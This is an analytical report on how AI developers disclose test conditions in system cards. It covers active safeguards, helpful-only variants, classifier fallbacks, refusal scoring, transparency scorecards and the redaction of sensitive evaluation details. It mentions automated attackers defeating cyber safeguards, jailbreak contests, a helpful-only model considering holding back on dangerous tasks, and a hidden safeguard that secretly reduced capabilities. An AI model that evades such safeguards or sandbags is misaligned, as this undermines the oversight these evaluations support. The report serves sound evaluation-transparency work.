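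In its document on Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google says it takes rivals' scores from their own reports unless it notes otherwise. This is efficient and fairly generous to the rivals, since each company has a reason to run its own model well. But one row can then hold three models in three scaffolds, with three rules for counting attempts. Apart from CyScenarioBench, every gap between Claude and a rival in the table above is ten points or less, slightly smaller than the gap Starace found by moving Gemini from one scaffold to another with the same tools.

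## Do system cards say which safeguards were active during testing?

Anthropic and OpenAI now report which safeguards were active for many of the tests in their system cards, often test by test. This information can still be hard to interpret because "safeguards off" has more than one meaning, and because a different model may complete part of a test when safeguards are on.

### Why one model can need two sets of results

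A developer that tests a model without safeguards is estimating what it could do if attackers got around the filters, or stole the weights and ran the model without any. A developer that tests with safeguards on is estimating how the model will behave for ordinary users. The same model could score high on a hacking test without safeguards and low with them, so readers need to know which were active to judge whether a score reflects the danger of the underlying model or of the public product.

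Risk thresholds usually apply to the underlying model. For example, to show that a model is below OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, a developer needs a low score on a test that no filter interrupted.

Testers can remove two kinds of safeguard separately. Refusal training changes the model's weights, while classifiers are separate programs that screen requests and answers. A developer may therefore test three versions of a model: a "helpful-only" version with little or no refusal training, the normal model without classifiers, and the normal model with them.

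### Inability, refusal or filter

Heron 2, the invented model from the STREAM example, solved 18 of 40 network-intrusion tasks (45%) with its refusal training and classifier in place. Suppose that, of the other 22 tasks, the classifier stopped 12, Heron 2 refused four, and it tried and failed six. It would then have solved 18 of the 24 tasks it attempted (75%). Without safeguards, it might have solved between 18 and 34 of the 40 tasks (45% to 85%). But if neither safeguard had stopped anything, 45% would be a fair measure of its ability.

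To tell these cases apart, readers need to know which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, how many tasks each safeguard stopped, and how the developer scored the stopped tasks. They also need to know whether another model took over. STREAM's item on safeguards covers much of this.

A developer can also test safeguards on tasks the model is able to do, so that a failure is probably due to the safeguards. When Anthropic tested the cyber safeguards of Claude Fable 5, it used tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. An automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of them and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their default safeguards, but got Fable 5 to complete only 5%. Fable 5 is the strongest of the three models, so its low score reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

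Testing a helpful-only version, by contrast, shows what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Anthropic used one to test whether its new model could run online influence campaigns in a simulation. The helpful-only version met 67.1% of the success criteria in a voter-suppression scenario and 46.8% in one about political polarisation. The fully trained version refused almost from the first turn. Readers who saw only those refusals would be reassured about the product but would not learn how capable the underlying model was.

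### One model, two configurations

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners without the new filters. Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and attempts to copy the model by training on its answers.

When a classifier fires, the result depends on how someone is using Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Through the API, which lets other software call the model, the request fails with a stated reason unless the customer has turned on the fallback to Opus. Two testers using different setups could therefore get quite different scores from the same model.

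In the card, Anthropic says that it chose which configuration to test according to context and noted its choice each time. The main choices were:

| Tests | Version |
|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials on biological and chemical weapons | Mostly an earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | An earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Mythos 5 |
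| Hacking ability | Mythos 5, safeguards off |
| Strength of the cyber safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards |
| Harmful requests in conversation | Both |
| Misuse of agents; prompt injection | Mythos 5 (helpful-only for influence campaigns) |
| Alignment | Mythos 5, with a smaller set of tests on Fable 5 |
| General benchmarks | Mythos 5, Fable 5 or both |

These labels are better than most, but several need careful reading. "Safeguards off" in the hacking tests appears to mean that Anthropic removed the classifiers but left the refusal training in place. Leaving it in place probably made little difference, because a model that writes a working Firefox exploit in 88.4% of trials can't have refused often. For biology, Anthropic did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, though it expected their risk-relevant abilities to be similar. It noticed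 that the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or holding back on dangerous tasks, but judged that this did not affect its conclusions much.

Anthropic published no hacking scores for Fable 5, arguing that the classifiers fire so consistently that the model performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. This is strong evidence that they recognise such work, but Fable 5's score is still inferred, and a single measured score would have been more convincing.

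Much of the evidence on the strength of Fable 5's safeguards comes from tests of Opus 4.8 with similar protections. By 5 June, a public contest to defeat the protections on Opus 4.8 had received about 100,000 attempts, while a private contest on Fable 5 had received 2,000. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are not identical.

The agent misuse tests have the opposite gap, since Anthropic ran them only on Mythos 5 so that the filters would not obscure the model's own behaviour. That makes sense for studying the model, but Fable 5's users sometimes get responses from Opus 4.8 instead. Opus refused more of the malicious coding requests than Mythos did (95.24% against 90.25%) but fewer of the malicious computer-use tasks (81.70% against 85.71%). The fallback to Opus could therefore make Fable 5 safer for coding but less safe for computer use. Anthropic describes the fallback as an extra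 layer of protection, which is plausible, but these results don't establish it.

Where Anthropic tested both configurations, the filters sometimes mattered less than the system prompt. Fable 5 gave harmless responses to 96.94% of harmful single requests and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5's rate to 98.51%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests that Fable 5 refused from 0.01% to 0.49%.

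### Benchmark scores with a fallback

In the card's summary of general benchmarks, only four of the 26 rows give scores for both configurations, while 15 give only Mythos 5's score and seven give only Fable 5's. Anthropic tested only Mythos 5 on the biology and physics benchmarks and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Science questions are among those most likely to trigger the classifiers. Readers who compare these scores with GPT-5.5's probably can't use Mythos 5, though they can use GPT-5.5.

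Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of the four tests with both scores, shows what the fallback can cost. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 handed over to Opus in 20.9% of its trials. If Opus were 5.3 points worse than Mythos on every kind of task, the handovers should have lowered Fable's score by about

0.209 × 5.3 ≈ 1.1 points,

but the actual difference was 3.7. Perhaps the classifiers fired on tasks where Opus is especially weak, or perhaps changing models halfway through a task does some damage. With only 89 tasks in the benchmark, chance could also explain much of the difference. Anthropic's disclosure of the handover rate at least makes this calculation possible.

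Anthropic reported no separate ProgramBench score for Fable 5, because the classifiers block the rebuilding of compiled programs.

### How outside evaluators scored refusals

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on. Opus 4.8 took over in roughly 8% of tasks across the company's Intelligence Index, a set of ten benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. The rate was 2% on GDPval-AA, a test of office and professional work. Anthropic had said that fallback occurs in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. These figures are compatible because Anthropic counted sessions rather than benchmark tasks, and ordinary users ask fewer hard science questions.

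Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam in these tests, six points below the 59.0% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5 without tools. Most of the difference probably comes from how Artificial Analysis and Anthropic ran the test, since Opus 4.8 also scored about four points lower with Artificial Analysis. The filters may explain some of the rest, as they triggered a fallback on 9% of the questions.

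Vals AI, another evaluation company, published two sets of scores, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. One included Opus's answers to the requests Fable 5 refused, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered Fable 5's score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

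The 37.6-point gap is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly, so Fable answered at most 62.4% of the questions itself. It answered 55.56% of the whole test correctly, so it was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered (0.5556 / 0.6238 ≈ 0.89). Its rank of 94th fairly reflects how poorly it would serve a chemist whose software has no fallback, but is a very poor measure of how much science it knows.

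Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, separates the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those in which Opus took part. This required searching event logs, because the answers did not show the switch to Opus. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% on those where Opus took part. The classifiers don't choose tasks at random, so the tasks Fable did alone may be easier or harder than the rest. To account for this, the paper compares other models on those same tasks, of which GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%.

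They reported a combined score of 22.0% for Fable, but the two pass rates above and their reported refusal rate of about 35% would give about 21%. They may have counted refusals and handovers differently.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract reasoning tests, published no verified score for Fable 5 because it did not want to expose its private questions. Anthropic required users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days.

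Even a clearly labelled result can go out of date when a developer adjusts its filters. Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, to do some searching for software vulnerabilities that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. Artificial Analysis found that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens on its index. The earlier figure of 8% was a share of tasks, so the two figures don't show whether fallback became less common. A card or test report needs to give the date and unit along with a fallback rate.

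### The safeguard that users could not see

When Anthropic first published the card on 9 June, it disclosed that one of Fable 5's safeguards "will not be visible to the user". This was the background safeguard that Simula criticised, and it applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as work on the systems used to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but with reduced abilities.

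Many users objected, and Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. Using an invisible safeguard allowed it to target requests more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false alarms. Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

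Anthropic's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a broader filter affects more people who are doing nothing wrong. But an invisible safeguard is especially bad for outside evaluation, because if Fable 5 did poorly on a machine-learning task, a tester could not tell, even from logs, whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had held it back. Disclosing the safeguard made the card more complete but gave outsiders no way to check a particular result.

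The current card describes the original safeguard only briefly, in the section on model welfare, where Anthropic says it involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Readers interpreting a test from Fable 5's first days may therefore need an older copy of the card.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states whether safeguards were active for several groups of safety tests. It ran the tests on difficult conversations without system-level safeguards and the jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in production. It kept the protections for users under 18 in place for the tests concerning that age group. These statements are clear, but they apply to tests of how safely Astra behaves, not of how dangerous its abilities are.

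OpenAI tested a dangerous capability with 60 biology questions and accounted for refusals by counting them as correct in a second score. This suits short questions but would be much less informative for a long hacking task, where counting a refusal as a success could greatly exaggerate the model's ability. Testing a helpful-only version, as Anthropic does, measures ability directly, though in a slightly different model.

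For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind published a model card and a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that covers its tests for severe risks. Readers who want to know the conditions of those tests need both documents, and they can't assume that a statement about safeguards in the model card also applies to the tests in the report.

Developers can also monitor a model's written reasoning as a safeguard. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five indicators for developers to report on this. It found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported all five, although each indicator was reported by at least one developer.

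## Why do the broad transparency scorecards disagree?

In December 2025, xAI scored 14 out of 100 on one transparency scorecard and about 80% on another. Broad scorecards grade whole companies, or everything a developer has published about a model. They disagree mainly because their makers chose different things to count. They also differ in who assigns the scores and what evidence those people see. Evaluation conditions are only a small part of any of these scorecards, so a company's total is a poor guide to how fully it reports its tests.

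### What each scorecard counts

The score of 14 comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have run since 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a company's main model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. A company that publishes thorough safety tests but keeps its training data secret will therefore get a low total. OpenAI scored 35, with no more than three of the 34 points for resources.

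The figure of 80% comes from *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), which scored the public documentation of 50 models against a weighted list of topics. Safety evaluations, such as tests for jailbreaks and deception, carry 25% of the weight, and critical risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, carry 20%. Training data carries only 15%. Developers also earn points for basic facts, such as the types of input and output (two points each) and the name of the organisation (one point). Frontier developers routinely publish much of this information. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%.

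The weights don't explain the whole gap for xAI. Safety evaluations, critical risks and mitigations are worth 49 points in the Atlas, so a developer that scores 80% must have earned at least 29 of them. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, xAI got none of the ten points for risks and mitigations. Timing is probably part of the reason. The index scored Grok 3, which had no system card, whereas the Atlas appeared after xAI had begun to publish cards. Timing is a weaker explanation for Meta, because both scorecards covered Llama 4. Meta still got about 80% in the Atlas and only one of the index's ten points for risks and mitigations. The Atlas seems to give much more credit for the same kind of information.

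Changing the topics can also reverse a ranking. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models, from 0 to 3 on each of seven social topics. Meta averaged 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Meta did well largely because it averaged 2.75 on environmental costs, where OpenAI averaged 0.29 and Anthropic zero. The Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks the three companies in the opposite order.

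Many of the 186 reports contained nothing at all on a topic:

| Topic | Reports with nothing on it |
|---|---|
| Working conditions of data and moderation staff | 91.9% |
| Privacy | 82.8% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65.1% |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% |
| Financial costs | 53.8% |
| Sensitive content | 50.0% |

These gaps are large, but the study left out dangerous-capability reporting. Its sample also includes universities, small companies and models from as early as 2018, so it doesn't measure frontier system cards in particular.

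The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do as well as what they disclose. It covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas, including governance, current harms and safety frameworks. One of the six indicators in its Risk Assessment area is how openly a company discloses its elicitation strategy for dangerous-capability evaluations. None of the other three scorecards has an indicator so close to evaluation conditions. But the panel gives one letter grade for all six indicators, so a company could make up for poor disclosure of elicitation with strong outside testing or a good bug bounty (a reward for people who report flaws).

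### What they show about evaluations

Nine of the 100 indicators on the Foundation Model Transparency Index directly concern evaluations. A company could publish nothing about its tests and still, in principle, score 91. The results on those indicators are more useful to a reader of system cards than the total. Wan and colleagues give the number of companies that met eight of them:

| What the company disclosed | Companies (of 13) |
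|---|---|
| Capability evaluations, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |
| Risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 1 |
| Outside parties contracted to evaluate risks | 5 |
| How well mitigations work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 0 |

The ninth indicator concerns outside evaluation before release.

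Twelve companies got the point for capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) got it for risk evaluations. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help to sell a model, while publishing its risks could expose a company to lawsuits. Google did not get the point for risk evaluations, although its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was detailed enough for the STREAM auditors to include. This may be because the indicator covers only results published at release, and Google's card came three weeks later.

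The indicators for whether a test can be repeated are all-or-nothing. A developer that describes its scaffold, number of attempts and exclusions but withholds its code scores zero, the same as one that describes none of them. This makes the index too coarse to separate frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI each got one of the four points for capabilities, although Anthropic's model in that edition, Claude 4, had a 122-page system card and xAI's had none.

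The Atlas is even less informative about evaluation conditions, because it has no topic for the scaffold, the attempts or the exclusions. A developer can earn all five points for cyber risk by giving "substantive, specific, and actionable information". The paragraph about Heron 2, the invented model from the STREAM example, would have a good chance of earning all five, although it got zero for elicitation under STREAM because it never mentioned the prompt.

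Reuel and colleagues do distinguish between reporting a result and explaining it. A report gets 2 on a topic if it gives a concrete score on a named benchmark but few details about the method, and 3 if it describes the test well enough for readers to understand the result in context. This is a sensible way to grade evaluation reporting, and it could work for hacking or biology tests too. Few developer reports reached 3 on any of the social topics.

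### Who does the marking, and from what evidence

For each model and topic, the Atlas used software to search the web for system cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then independently labelled the topic "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent" based on the results, and the Atlas used the majority label. Marking all 50 models cost less than $3. At that price, anyone could repeat the marking every month, which would be impractical for human auditors.

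Software may accept text that looks relevant but isn't. Mamirov and colleagues tried the system on several kinds of model but do not report checking its labels against human ones. Wan and colleagues did compare software with people, using an agent built on Claude 4 to search for information about six companies. On average, the agent found more than the human team on 13 indicators per company and less on eight. But some of what it found only appeared to be relevant, and only an expert could tell. Such errors would raise the Atlas's scores and could explain some of the gap between the two scorecards on Meta.

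Even so, the Atlas found large gaps. Deception tests were worth four points per model, or 200 across the 50 models, and developers lost 148 of those points, about three-quarters.

Two people marked every indicator for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks before discussing the rest. Companies could then see their scores and reply, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average, mostly because companies clarified or added to their disclosures. A company that replies will therefore tend to score higher than an equally open one that does not.

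Scores also depend on who gathers the evidence. For the 2025 edition, seven companies wrote their own reports and averaged about 54 points, while the research team compiled reports for the other six, which averaged about 25. Some of that gap must come from selection, since secretive companies have less reason to take part. But a company writing its own report also knows where its information is and can publish something new to earn a point.

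Seven experts graded companies for the 2026 AI Safety Index, using evidence that the Future of Life Institute had collected up to 3 June, including survey answers from five of the nine companies. Each expert graded only the areas that suited their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. An expert could therefore give little weight to a long but uninformative card. However, readers cannot retrace the grades, because the experts chose their own weights and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice.

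For the study of social impacts, 16 volunteers scored the reports. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and gave the same mark on 85.4% of them. Reuel and colleagues also scored evaluations by outsiders, which averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. That comparison is harsh on developers because the team searched for outside studies by topic, so every study it found covered its topic, while a developer's report got a zero for each topic it left out.

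### How an average can fall when nobody discloses less

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. (The exact 2025 figure is 40.69, which the paper's abstract gives as 40.) The fall after 2024 does not by itself show that companies became less open, because an average can drop by this much without any company disclosing less.

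Suppose an index scores three invented companies on ten yes-or-no items. Alder meets eight, Birch six and Cedar four. The next year, all three publish the same information as before, but the index's makers replace three easy items that every company had met, such as naming the benchmarks, with three harder ones, such as publishing the test code. Each company meets only one of the new items, so each loses two points. The makers also add a fourth company, Dogwood, which publishes nothing about its tests.

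| Company | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 6 |
| Birch | 6 | 4 |
| Cedar | 4 | 2 |
| Dogwood | – | 0 |
| **Average** | **6 (60%)** | **3 (30%)** |

The harder items lower the average from 60% to 40%, and adding Dogwood lowers it to 30%. Even if each of the original three companies had met one more item in the second year, the average would have fallen to (7 + 5 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 3.75, or 37.5%. To separate these effects from real change, the makers could score the original three companies' first-year documents on the new items. The average for those three would be 40% in both years.

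The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index used the same 100 indicators but different evidence. In 2023, the research team searched for public information itself. In 2024, it asked companies to submit reports, and each company made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average. They had become more open, since anyone could now read the reports. But they had written the reports for the index, so the higher average is weak evidence that their system cards had improved.

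In 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, often to raise the standard. A company could previously earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even in terms as general as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model for after the initial training. A company that published the same description in both years could therefore lose the point.

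The companies changed as well. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 with scores of 26, 32, 14 and 14. The 13 companies' scores add up to 529, so the nine that had also been in the 2024 edition averaged

(529 − 86) / 9 ≈ 49.

The four newcomers therefore lowered the average by about eight points, roughly half of the 17-point fall. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's official summary of its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Anthropic and Mistral both wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic's score fell by five points and Mistral's by 37, so a company's score doesn't always fall much when it stops writing its own report.

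Some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell 14 points and Meta's fell 29, but these drops combine any real cutbacks in disclosure with the effect of the stricter indicators. IBM and Writer gained points despite the stricter indicators. Wan and colleagues conclude that progress on transparency "has deteriorated", but these averages don't support so strong a claim. A fairer comparison would use only the nine unchanged indicators and the nine returning companies, though it would cover a small part of what the index measures.

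The 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Some citations to Wan and colleagues give the year as 2026, but they refer to the journal version of the same paper.

**Changes in the AI Safety Index.** The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rated the detail in each company's reporting on dangerous-capability evaluations as high, moderate or minimal, and counted pages. The December 2025 edition dropped the ratings and page counts and listed the tests and methods that each company had disclosed.

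Llama 4 appears in both editions. In July, the institute described Meta's reporting on cyberattacks as having "minimal details" and no quantitative results. In December, it listed threat modelling and the construction of test challenges under "methodological details". The December entry doesn't contain any scores either, though a reader could easily take it to mean that Meta had published more.

The December format is better for finding out about evaluation conditions. For example, the entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro records that Google used METR's scaffold with minimal changes on the RE-Bench research tasks, and left out two tests because they needed internet access. The xAI entries differ because the company's reporting changed. The Future of Life Institute had found no system card for Grok 3 in July, but by December xAI had published one for Grok 4, which gave results on biology, chemistry and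 hacking and named the agent software. The card still had nothing on AI research and development, a gap the institute criticised again in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute changed its indicators less between December 2025 and July 2026, carrying over 35 and adding two, both outside Risk Assessment. Several Risk Assessment grades still changed considerably. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a B in the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) but fell to C+ in 2026, matching Google DeepMind's unchanged grade. Meta rose from D to D+, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai dropped to F.

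These grades do not show that Anthropic and OpenAI became less open about their tests. The institute praised Anthropic's "strong elicitation" in the same edition that lowered its grade. The panel had a new member, the companies had newer models, and the experts may have expected more of tests for models that can do more harm. Without the individual grades or fixed weights, nobody outside the institute can tell which of these affected the grades.

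Reuel and colleagues avoid changing indicators by scoring reports from 2018 to 2025 on one scale. But the quarterly averages fluctuate because different developers release models in each quarter. The average was 0.28 for the 22 models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.66 for the 11 released in the third. Following one developer over time gives better evidence of a trend. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one.

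### The scorecards side by side

| Scorecard | What it counts | Unit | Marker | Can its editions be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | 100 yes-or-no disclosures, nine of them directly about evaluations | Company, through its main model | Research team, after hearing from the companies | 2023 with 2024, allowing for the new company reports. 2025 with earlier years only on nine indicators |
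| AI Safety Index | Safety practices and disclosure, on 37 indicators in 2026 | Company | Expert panel, using letter grades | Roughly, from December 2025. The indicators are nearly the same, but the weights are unknown |
| AI Transparency Atlas | Topics covered, weighted towards safety | Model, averaged by developer | Three language models, by majority vote | Only one edition so far |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Detail on seven social topics, from 0 to 3 | Report on one model | 16 volunteers | One study, with a single scale for reports from 2018 to 2025 |

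## Why do developers leave conditions out, and can the gaps be filled safely?

Developers have some good reasons to withhold details of their tests, mostly test questions, specialised prompts and the inner workings of scaffolds. These reasons rarely justify leaving out the number of attempts, the number of excluded tasks or whether safeguards were on.

### What each reason can justify

The most serious reason for leaving conditions out is that the details could help an attacker. If testers spend six weeks finding prompts and tools that make a model much better at planning an attack, a full account of their method would save an attacker those six weeks. This justifies withholding the specialised parts of a scaffold and the exact way testers got around a safeguard. It may also justify withholding the content of an excluded task. It doesn't justify hiding whether safeguards were on, because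 knowing that doesn't show an attacker how to defeat them. Disclosing the number of attempts is safer still, because someone determined to misuse a model will keep trying anyway.

The history of STREAM supports this division. McCaslin and colleagues changed or removed criteria that the experts they consulted flagged as potentially sensitive. The final checklist still includes the sampling strategy, the number of runs, the choice of tasks and the active safeguards.

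Another reason for leaving conditions out is that published test questions can leak into training data. This is a strong reason to keep a private test's questions private, including the wording of any that were excluded. It doesn't justify omitting the scaffold, the number of attempts or the safeguards, and it is a weak reason to withhold every example question. If Anthropic published one of the 33 questions in its private bioweapons test and a later model memorised the answer, the model's score would rise by at most about three percentage points. Anthropic could also drop that question from later tests.

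Commercial secrecy mainly concerns scaffolds. A scaffold that adds ten points to a coding score may be part of what a company sells. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers at AI companies study one another's system cards to learn how competitors handle problems such as monitoring. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, wants more of this, though a company's lawyers might object. Secrecy can justify withholding a scaffold's code and prompts, or the design of a classifier, but not the name of an open-source scaffold. A count of attempts or exclusions also has little commercial value. A developer with a secret scaffold could run the test with a public one as well and report both scores.

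Short release schedules are also a problem. Several in-house teams and outside evaluators may be running and reviewing tests days before a launch, which makes errors more likely. Time pressure can excuse thin analysis, such as a missing comparison between two scaffolds, but it is a poor excuse for omitting the conditions, because someone has to choose the scaffold, the number of attempts and the safeguards before the test can start. Excluded runs are a partial exception, since a team may still be deciding which runs were valid when the card is due. The developer can still add that information later. OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra nineteen days after publishing it.

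The last reason is the work disclosure takes. Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* that many proposed disclosure mandates would do little for end users and could overwhelm startups. The article appeared on the website of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has an interest in the question because it invests in startups. Still, a three-person company can't write a 200-page card, and most customers wouldn't read one. That is a good argument for exempting small companies and for leaving out long explanations, but it is much weaker for frontier developers, which already write long documents. The invented paragraph about Heron 2 covers the scaffold, attempts and safeguards in about 70 words. Describing fifty tests at that length would take 3,500 words, roughly a ninth of an average system card.

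So none of these reasons explains why a card would omit the number of attempts or a count of excluded tasks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* suggests that developers may simply not have thought to include the items missing from all three cards it examined. Some may also prefer not to draw attention to a generous setting, and a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

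### Redaction and attestation

For a dangerous test question, the simplest remedy is to black out the dangerous part. STREAM's invented example, a question about modifying a pathogen, hides the pathogen and the trait to be changed but keeps the four things an answer must contain. In the sample answer, labels give the approximate length of each missing passage, and a note places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers learn that the test demands long, step-by-step answers, which they could not learn from a score alone. The same approach could work for a scaffold. Heron 2's developer might write that the model had "a command line, a web browser and one specialised tool that we do not describe".

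When redaction would leave too little information, STREAM allows attestation. The developer gives the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and discloses this in the card. That party then provides a statement about the details for the card.

How much attestation helps depends on its wording. "The elicitation followed best practice" gives readers an expert's opinion but not the facts behind it. "The testers made one attempt at each task, and the undisclosed tool raised the score by six points" would let them interpret the result while keeping the tool secret. Attestation does little to help readers compare models. If two developers each have an expert vouch for a secret scaffold, both may have tested their models well, but readers still can't tell how much of the gap between the scores comes from the scaffolds.

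The party that vouches for a test must also be independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have full editorial control and should not accept payment that depends on their findings. It also says they should be open about their methods, their access and the terms of the evaluation.

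*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds loopholes in the Forum's longer independence standard, AEF-1. According to Bak-Coleman, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. These loopholes give a sceptical reader less reason to trust an attestation, though they don't show that any evaluator has softened a finding.

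Readers also need to know that the system the evaluator examined is the one they are using. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) points out that outsiders can't currently confirm this, or that a test transcript is complete. Tang compares AI models with operating systems, for which publishing a hash of each component is now normal. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could publish the hash of a secret scaffold, and an auditor could later use the hash to check that it had received the same files.

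### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, proposes sorting information by who may see it. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers only tests of biological risk.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Models tested, general methods, one example question, main findings, limitations |
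| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, scaffolding and fine-tuning |
| 3 | The developer, evaluators and national security bodies that need the information | Exploitable weaknesses in a model, private datasets, training data |

The tiers don't name attempts or exclusions, but both fit under Tier 1, where developers should explain their calculations in enough detail for readers to assess the results critically. Tier 1 also includes risk levels before and after safeguards. Ways around a safeguard belong in Tier 3 until the developer fixes the weakness or a set period passes, such as 12 months.

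Scaffolds are the disputed case. In a footnote, the Forum says that many experts wanted details of scaffolding and fine-tuning to be public, but there wasn't enough agreement to put them in Tier 1. It suggests publishing general principles, such as the use of tools, or the number of hours that testers spent improving the model's performance. Hours are easy to report and reveal nothing sensitive, but they are a weak substitute, since a team can spend 200 hours on a scaffold that doesn't work. Putting all scaffold details in Tier 2 also seems too cautious. Anyone can already download a standard ReAct loop, so naming it doesn't help an attacker. Making ordinary scaffolds public and keeping specialised biological tools in Tier 2 would protect nearly as much.

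The tier can also depend on the result. Some experts told the Forum that a developer should disclose more when it claims a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and there is less to hide. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall risk level. This is reasonable, although readers who know the rule may take a sudden lack of detail as a sign that the model crossed the threshold.

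### Assurance levels

An auditor with access to private records can check what a card leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The costs below are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Duration | Cost | What auditors can detect | What they still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
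| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Most of what the company tells them |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | That the areas they sample are typical |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | That the monitoring works |
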